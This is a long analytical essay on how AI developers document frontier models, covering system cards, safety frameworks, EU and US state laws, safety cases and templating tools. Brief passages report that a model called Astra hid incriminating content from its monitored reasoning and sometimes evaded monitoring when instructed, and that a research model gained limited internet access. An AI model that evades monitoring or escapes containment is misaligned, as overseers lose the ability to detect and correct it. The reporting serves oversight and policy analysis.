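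Even OpenAI's own cards are not always comparable with one another. The company warns that its policies, test sets and scoring methods change, so readers should generally compare new scores with older ones only if the new card repeats the older scores.

OpenAI does include unwelcome findings, despite the incentive to leave them out. Its models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the company monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

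*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes judging a system card by whether an outside reader can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk, rather than by the card's length.

OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor partly passes. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also describes its monitoring and the limits of that monitoring. Outsiders can follow the argument, but they cannot repeat the test because the tasks are internal. In the 2025 Index, only IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce.

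Long documents also contain mistakes, which developers can correct after publication. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its June card after two days because, among other errors, it had labeled several figures showing Fable's results "Mythos". Both companies list such changes at the top of the card, but anyone who quoted the first version may now have the wrong number.

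### Late and missing cards

The best-documented case of a late model card is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it still had no card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that a card was forthcoming.

An AI governance expert called the card meagre when Google published it. Google then said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Critics also complained about Meta's Llama 4 card, which was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

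These replies depend on which models should get a full report. A company can reasonably choose not to repeat hundreds of pages after every small update, but a version adapted for programming or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model, and a report on the original won't show that. The company also decides which models are new or powerful enough to need a report, except where a law now determines this.

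Late reporting was common in 2025. Of the 13 companies in that year's Index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested their main model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

Google has since published cards for many smaller models, but some depend heavily on other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations. Yet readers of the Gemini 3.7 Flash card have to turn to an older card for some of those limitations. The evaluation section of Google DeepMind's (2026) card for a robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, gives no results and only refers readers to figures in the announcement. A reviewer who only counted headings would mark such a card as complete.

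It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model card was published late. Google DeepMind's index of model cards lists one date for each, which may be the date of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, three months after the model's release, and doesn't show when the card first appeared.

Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Dragan and Popa's post followed on 13 October. Whether the public had to wait 13 days for the information in that post depends on whether limited access counts as a release.

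A related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index still had no separate entry for it. Google may have documented the model in another card or on another page, but a reader who relied on the index would not know where to look.

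## Safety frameworks and the documents that laws require

Unlike a system card, a safety framework applies to all of a developer's most capable models, and the developer writes it before knowing the test results. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to write one, along with several other documents.

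### What a framework contains

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares such policies, which the non-profit was the first to propose, and quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework at length.

OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Staff write a threat model for each area, describing specifically how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and an internal safety group reviews and approves it. Each threat model leads to two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological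 threat than the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the laboratory work itself if someone connected it to the right equipment.

OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model against theft during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because staff could still misuse it or lose control of it.

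On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Readers of the framework would have known that this finding called for stronger safeguards, but not how strong, because OpenAI itself judges when it has minimised a risk sufficiently.

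### How many developers have a framework, and how far they agree

When METR first compared safety frameworks, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed ones. By December 2025 there were twelve. METR looked for nine elements in each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would call for new safeguards | 9 |
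| Model security | Protection against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against dangerous uses | 12 |
| Halting release | When it would stop a planned release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers avoid underestimating a model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
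| Updates | How it revises the framework | 12 |

Every element appears in more than half of the frameworks, which fits the prediction that AI documents would share a core of topics. Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere's contains only four. METR found these elements by comparing the first three frameworks, so those three would be expected to contain them all. The other nine are better evidence of agreement, and they contain 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%.

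A framework can also include an element in a weak form. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but the passage it quotes describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". OpenAI makes a much firmer commitment, stating that it does not deploy a model it rates High without adequate safeguards.

The thresholds are hard to compare. Suppose tests show that a model greatly helps people with little training to make a known biological weapon. The model is High under OpenAI's framework. Microsoft's framework has four levels, and the model is High if those people count as medium-skilled (Microsoft's example is someone with a science or engineering education) and Critical if they count as low-skilled. Anthropic numbers its levels, and Google DeepMind measures the additional harm it expects relative to a world without generative AI.

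The frameworks agree more on which dangers to cover. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons in some form, and about as many cover cyberattacks, but only six cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere's framework covers everyday harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

METR recorded which elements were present but did not grade them, whereas the Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) assessed eight companies in December 2025 in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and governance. The July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covered nine. In that edition, the panel judged safety frameworks on four indicators and gave one B−, one C+, one C, one C−, one D, two D−s and two Fs. These grades average about 1.2 on the index's scale, where a C is worth 2.0. The companies averaged somewhat higher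 on sharing information (1.6) and much lower on "existential safety" (0.4), which concerns their preparations for severe AI failures.

Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades depend on the panel's view of what a good framework would be, and the institute that publishes the index campaigns for tighter control of AI. The grades are most useful for comparing companies.

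### Who must produce what

The oldest current commitment is voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The G7 countries' Hiroshima process, named after their 2023 summit in Japan, led to a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, administers the questionnaire and publishes the answers.

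A June 2026 US executive order called for another voluntary framework, under which developers would give the federal government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Officials would receive the model itself, so this is not strictly a documentation requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

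The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can use its Code of Practice to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show their compliance another way.

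The Code's transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Oliver and Bommasani describe its Model Documentation Form as an easy way to compile the necessary facts (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Developers give the information to regulators on request and help companies that build products on the model meet their own obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert (*European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025).

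The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model. The framework must include at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached, and an estimate of when a future model will exceed the highest level reached so far. The Model Report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid.

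California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model between the two thresholds needs the EU's safety documents but not California's. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), every developer of a covered model must publish a short transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework covering ten topics and add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report. Only these larger developers face penalties.

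New York's legislators repealed their original RAISE Act before it took effect and replaced it with a version that closely follows California's SB 53. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ten framework topics and the contents of the transparency report in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match SB 53 almost word for word, but New York also requires a statement that identifies the developer's owners and contacts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

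| Source | Document | Recipient | Public? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Anyone | Yes | February 2025 | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Completed questionnaire | OECD | Yes | April 2025 for the first round | None |
| US voluntary framework | Access to the model | Federal government | No | Up to 30 days before release | None stated |
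| EU Code, transparency chapter | Model Documentation Form | Regulators on request; in part, companies building on the model | No | At release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Framework and Model Report | AI Office | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework two weeks before release; report at release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
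| SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Anyone | Yes | Report at release; changes to the framework within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | No | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The three documents in SB 53 | Anyone; internal-use summaries go to a state office | All but the internal-use summaries | As in SB 53, but the state must agree to any other schedule for the summaries | $1 million, then $3 million |
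| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Statement of ownership and contacts | State office | The state publishes a list of filers | Before operating in New York, then every two years | $1,000 a day |

The EU fines are for breaches of the AI Act itself, since the Code is voluntary. They can be far larger than the American ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California can penalise.

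Developers must also report serious incidents. They have 15 days in California and will have 72 hours in New York, but both states cut the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, they have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

### One release in the EU and California

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has signed the whole EU Code and releases a model in the EU and California on 1 December 2026. The model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so both the EU and California rules apply.

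Before the release, the developer asked 100 novices, in an exercise, to plan how to produce a known pathogen. Half could use the model and half had only a search engine. Those with the model got 45% of the steps right, and the others got 30%. The developer decided that this result reached its threshold for biological risk and added filters that block requests for this kind of help.

| Document | Due | What it contains about the test |
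|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | 17 November | The threshold and the safeguards it triggers |
| EU Model Report | 1 December | Full results, methods and scoring, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs |
| EU Model Documentation Form | 1 December | Nothing, since it describes the model's design, data and uses |
| EU detailed records | On request, for at least ten years | A detailed description of the test and its results |
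| EU public summary | No fixed date, and only if needed | A high-level description of the results and safeguards |
| California framework | Already online | The threshold and how the developer assesses it |
| California transparency report | 1 December | A summary of the assessment and its results, and how far outsiders were involved |
| California internal-use summary | Every three months | The result, if it affects the risk from the developer's own use of the model |

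That makes eight documents, though the developer can combine some of them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for instance, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53.

Most of the detail stays in the documents that go to the AI Office. The transparency report might contain only this: "In a test with novices, the model reached our threshold for biological risk. We added filters that block such requests. No outside evaluators took part." Readers would learn the conclusion but not the scores of 45% and 30% or the number of people tested, so they could not judge whether the model had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. The developer could publish more, and many system cards include more. The developer could also remove details that would endanger public safety, as long as it describes the type of information removed and explains why.

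If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can delay the full Model Report by up to 15 business days, in this case until 22 December. It must send an interim version without delay, but that version only has to include the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks. Californians could therefore read a summary of the biological test three weeks before EU officials see the results behind it.

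The same finding may also need two explanations, because the laws define serious risk differently. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons would probably matter under both laws, while a test of political manipulation might matter only in the EU.

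Mistakes also create extra work. If the developer discovers in January that it scored the exercise wrongly, it must find every document that contains the result. Under the EU Code, it must send the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of approving the update. SB 53 sets no deadline for correcting a transparency report, but a developer that knowingly leaves a misleading figure online risks a penalty for a false statement.

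### Why readers may need different documents

There is a good case for more than one document. An official who must decide whether the biological test was sound needs the exercise, the scoring rules and samples of the model's answers, but publishing all of that could help someone make a weapon. A company that builds a medical chatbot on the model needs to know its intended uses and technical limits, and has little use for the pathogen exercise. A member of the public may only want to know whether the developer found a serious danger and what it did about it.

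Confidentiality may also encourage candour. A developer might hesitate to describe how its unreleased models got around internal controls if rivals and journalists could read the account. In California, the summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders cannot see what the companies wrote.

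Confidential documents are useful only if a competent official reads them. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that its experts were constantly busy with urgent deadlines. If nobody has time to study the Model Reports, they could have as little effect as the unchecked forms that PLOS ONE collected. Academics and journalists can do some of the checking when a document is public.

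Different readers need different amounts of detail, but that does not explain why a developer should describe the same test in different terms for each government. A clinical trial's protocol, article and registry entry also have different readers, but all three can use the same description of the main outcome.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed another kind of document, the safety case, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would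 be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft.

OpenAI developed the idea in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

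A system card would list these as three separate facts, while a safety case would use them to support a claim, such as "this model cannot cause serious harm outside the company during training", and the developer would have to show that they are enough. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough, for example, depends on what the model could do in that time if it escaped. A critic can attack a particular step of the argument, which is difficult with a long list of test results.

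Safety cases would come earlier than most legally required documents, because a dangerous model can cause harm while it is still in training. They would also overlap with the EU's Model Report, in which developers must already justify the risk and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI could reuse much of the argument in both; otherwise, safety cases will add another document to write.

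### Publishing a framework and following it

Checking whether a company has published a framework is fairly easy. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, 12 (60%) had clearly done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

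Public lists may become a less reliable guide to which companies have a framework. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU Code. If one of its models counts as having systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office a framework, but it has to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore have a detailed framework that METR cannot find.

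It is much harder to establish whether companies do what their frameworks promise, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's decision on Astra counts in its favour, since the Critical label brought extra obligations and unwelcome attention. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a leading developer will stop work for eleven days for safety reasons, but not that OpenAI would stop for months while a competitor moved ahead.

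Outside assessments are less favourable. The Future of Life Institute announced its December 2025 index under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the index's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, so that count may now be too high.

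A company can no longer break a promise it has dropped, so its adherence to its safety framework may appear to improve without its models becoming any safer. Checking only whether companies follow their current frameworks would miss the dropped promise. Health guidelines are less open to this problem because researchers reporting a trial cannot delete an item from CONSORT.

The new laws could make safety frameworks vaguer. In California, and from January in New York, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which gives its promises legal force but also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A developer can still remove a strict condition if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set their thresholds, but it has no minimum standard for where those thresholds should be.

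The EU Code leaves less room for this. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why they changed each version, so the AI Office could object if a company dropped a safeguard that its competitors had kept. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The latest index came out a month earlier, so it cannot show whether companies behave differently when a regulator can demand information, inspect a model or order its recall.

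## Attempts to consolidate AI documentation

Researchers, lawmakers and standards bodies have tried to reduce the number of AI documents or the work of writing them. Lawmakers have gone furthest. California accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report, and New York replaced its first law with one modelled on California's. Most of the other attempts have produced a new template or a tool that works alongside existing templates.

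### A small common core

Mamirov and colleagues want to add a core of 20 to 30 facts about every high-impact model to existing cards. These include the model's intended uses, the exact names of the main tests, the general kinds of training data and the known areas of risk.

They rejected a wholly new standard partly because they feared that few developers would adopt it and that it would not fit existing tools. Their core is open to the same objection. They want developers to be required to publish it as a machine-readable file, so a company that already writes a system card would have one more thing to produce. At 36 entries, the core is also longer than planned.

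The core avoids the objection only when it serves as a scoring scheme, because the developer then writes nothing new.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to documenting tests. Its 27 questions are meant to provide a common foundation for more specialised standards, not to replace them. Both cores are still proposals, and neither team suggests retiring an older template.

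### Templates built from a law

Developers can ignore an academic template more easily than a legal requirement. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) therefore based three open-source templates, for data, models and applications, on the EU AI Act's rules on technical documentation. The templates refer to one another. For example, a team documenting a safety system for construction sites can link to the documents for its models and datasets instead of describing them again.

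Two earlier formats, Use Case Cards and AI Cards, were also meant to help with the AI Act. Lucaj and colleagues consider them too general to show how a team built, tested and monitored a system, and also find gaps in model cards and FactSheets. Developers of health guidelines usually justify a new checklist in the same way. As in health research, the older formats remain available alongside the new one, TechOps.

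TechOps received more testing than most health guidelines. Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after feedback from engineers, legal experts and managers at several companies. They then tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and the construction-site system. These trials suggest that people can complete the templates, but only regulators and courts can decide whether a completed set satisfies the law.

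### Checking one card against several laws

Some compliance software has a separate questionnaire for each law, but *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that needs only one description of an AI system. The user fills in an expanded model card, which took the practitioners in a 12-person study an average of 28 minutes. A language model then compares the card with each law passage by passage, skipping uninformative comparisons. The user gets a colour-coded map of possible violations and suggested fixes.

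Somebody has to redo a crosswalk between two templates whenever either one changes. PASTA works from the text of the laws, so its operators can add another law without changing the card.

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, California's consumer privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a proposed Canadian AI law. Checking a card against all five cost about $3 and took less than two minutes. One commercial product they list costs $799 a month and covers two frameworks.

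Yang and colleagues also compared PASTA's scores with those of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.76 for whether a passage was relevant to the system and 0.63 for whether the system violated it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this close alignment, which is generous for the second figure, and users most need to know about violations. PASTA therefore seems better suited to finding passages to show a lawyer than to declaring a product compliant. It also assesses only what is written on the card, so a safeguard that does not work would still count in the product's favor.

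PASTA reduces the number of forms a small company has to fill in, but not the number of laws that apply to it. It also adds its own version of the model card, which has not replaced any older version.

### Laws that accept an existing document

The most direct reduction in paperwork comes from a clause in California's SB 53 that lets a developer publish the contents of its transparency report "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). A company that already writes a system card only has to include the required facts in it, such as the supported languages and a way to contact the company. The clause does not cover the safety framework or the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which remain separate obligations.

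New York's law has a similar provision, according to Morrison Foerster, so one card can serve both states from January 2027. This is possible because New York repealed its original RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

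The repeal is the clearest case of withdrawal in AI documentation. It worked for the same reason as the merger that produced CONSORT: the owners of the older text agreed to give it up. But no company had yet had to comply with the original act, so the repeal prevented an extra set of requirements rather than removing one already in use. The two laws could also diverge again, because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the new act.

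California and New York can also accept compliance with other rules in place of their own, but only for reporting safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws or guidance as a safe harbour if they are similar to SB 53's standards or stricter, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Davis Polk, another law firm, describes a similar power in New York. Neither power lets a developer replace its transparency report with a document written for another government.

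California's clause on larger documents might still help a company that operates in Europe. The clause applies whatever the company's reason for writing the larger document, so a published EU Model Report that contained the facts California requires should count. In practice, though, companies send the full report to the AI Office and do not publish it. A Californian summary would not meet the EU requirement, because it leaves out most of the methods and results that the AI Office must receive.

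### Standards bodies and industry groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to give AI documents a common structure. In July 2026 it published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The template for models has eight main fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The template for datasets has seven.

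NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required. The draft that followed ten months later requires only the identification field in each. A model document containing only "Examplebot 2.1, released by Example Ltd on 3 March 2026" would probably conform. Mamirov and colleagues had warned that a global standard might settle for the lowest common denominator, and this draft comes close to that on completeness.

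The draft is stricter about where information goes. If a developer publishes test results, they must go in the evaluation field, which must not contain irrelevant material. Because developers now use many different headings, this could make it easier to compare large numbers of models. It would also make missing information easier to notice, though developers could still leave it out.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates flexible to suit any kind of organisation or model, and left stricter rules to "profiles". A profile adds fields to the template or makes optional ones compulsory for a particular use. The draft includes a default profile for models, but even there, evaluation is only recommended.

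Anyone may write a profile, whether for a field such as medicine, a technical type of model, a level of risk or a region with its own laws. A company that makes a high-risk medical imaging model for Europe could therefore face four profiles. Profiles are much like CONSORT's extensions. A profile may not contradict the main template, which should prevent some conflicts, but two profiles can still use different names for the same detail.

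Profiles will also depend on a parent document that may change. The draft already has a small version of CONSORT-AI's numbering problem. In the default profile for models, the version information entry refers readers to field 1.7.1, but the version identifier is in field 1.6.1.

NIST left out whole AI systems because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, had urged NIST to include clearer guidance on such systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST's definition of a model excludes filters that run outside it, so a document limited to the model could omit much of what separates Claude Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1.

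The draft must go through several more steps before it can become an international standard. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026, and the next version may be final. It will then go to the American committee that takes part in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If that committee proposes it and the international one accepts it, the usual negotiations will begin, with NIST as one of many participants.

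Any resulting standard would be voluntary, though it could gain some legal weight in California, where large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Datasheets and model cards would remain available. At best, developers would put the same contents into the new fields and stop using their old headings.

AI companies have also worked on reporting through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the results of biological safety tests by audience. The public gets the main findings, results on public tests and the limitations of the study. Trusted experts also get the detailed methods and a full account of how an attacker might use the model. Information about specific weaknesses in the model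 stays private.

This agreement covers who should see which information and does not replace any company's format. Still, with a shared rule like this, each company might not have to decide alone which details are too dangerous to publish.

### STREAM: a standard for one part of the document

It may be easier to agree on one section of a system card than on the whole. STREAM covers only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. McCaslin and colleagues supply an example answer for each criterion and a three-page template. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria for automatic grading do not apply if people graded the test answers.

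*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so the scores are a baseline and cannot show whether companies follow the standard.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met 8. Individually, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Each company could therefore improve its report considerably by including what its competitors already publish.

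The missing details can change how a reader interprets a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had not shown o3's improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI stated which version it used, but it could not have warned readers about the difference because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

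Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of one of these tests.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. One of these is to print a sample question, which Frontier Model Forum (2025) had also recommended in March, with any hazardous details removed. All three companies belong to the Forum, but its recommendation had no visible effect in the first few months. Another unmet criterion is a full account of how testers got the best performance out of the model. This may conflict with the Forum's advice, which recommends sharing in-depth methods only with trusted experts.

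The scores involve some judgement, and all three scorers had helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment before finalising the results. They chose unusually detailed reports, so the average report from that period was probably worse.

STREAM supplements the system card and has not replaced any older template. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and to AI that improves itself. If each of these areas gets its own list of criteria, system card writers will have several lists to work through, much as trial investigators have several checklist extensions.

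### Machine-readable formats and automatic drafting

If developers recorded each fact once in a standard file, software could produce whichever document a reader or regulator wanted. Mamirov and colleagues recommend such a file, and Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to publish both machine-readable and human-readable documents. But most existing cards are ordinary text, so several teams have tested whether language models can reorganise them or write new ones.

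MCTidy, the first tool in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), moves the contents of an existing model card into a standard template. To test it, the team broke 48 cards from Hugging Face into separate facts, typically 69 per card, and looked for each fact in the new version. The typical card lost 4.5% of its facts, or about three. Misplaced material appeared in 1.9% of the sections, and invented statements were rare.

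The second tool, MCGenie, writes a card from a model's files and any associated research paper. Of the 48 cards it wrote, 26 were entirely correct. The other 22 typically had one section with an error, such as a citation that did not support the text or a speculative claim. The tool was less consistent on sections that need interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, which readers may rely on when deciding whether to use a model.

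Developers today could see higher error rates than these, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long cards, and MCGenie did best when it could draw on a research paper, which many models lack. But MCTidy ran on a Gemini model from January 2025, and current language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested automatic drafting on a larger scale, with 2,541 models and datasets. Systems that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the source. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and two human experts rated a sample of 100 of them at about 4.1 out of 5 on average.

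A good argument for automation is that many developers of the more than two million models and datasets on Hugging Face have no time to write documentation. A card with one faulty section may be more useful to readers than no card. Automation also reduces the work of duplication, since a developer with one accurate record could use it to produce a model card, a NIST document and a Californian transparency report in minutes.

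But that convenience could weaken the case for having fewer templates. If an extra template takes developers almost no effort to complete, they have little reason to complain about it, and the people who write templates have little reason not to add it. There is no direct evidence of this yet, but three projects meant to make documentation easier have each produced another version of the model card, while the original remains in use. Toma and colleagues added two sections to the standard card, Zhang and colleagues added fields for generative AI, and Yang and colleagues expanded the card for PASTA.

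Developers may also benefit less from documentation when they stop writing it themselves. The practitioners who tried PASTA found filling in the card demanding, but valuable for thinking about their system's design. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. If software writes the card after the work is finished, it is too late for either benefit.

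The greater danger is text that nobody checks. The PLOS ONE trial showed that authors can complete a form without improving the paper, and software makes forms even easier to complete. The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found makes this worse if outsiders score cards for completeness, as Mamirov and colleagues do. A company that wants a high score would have a reason to choose the tool that fills in the most fields, even if it is less faithful. If another language model does the scoring, the company could raise its score with text that no person has read.

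Reorganising a card is safer than drafting one, because a person wrote the original and a reviewer can compare the two versions fact by fact. Toma and colleagues found that MCTidy's errors were concentrated in a few sections, so a short check could catch most of them. With a drafted card, someone who knows the model has to read the whole card and notice what is missing, such as a safety test the team never ran, because the software can only work from what the team wrote down.
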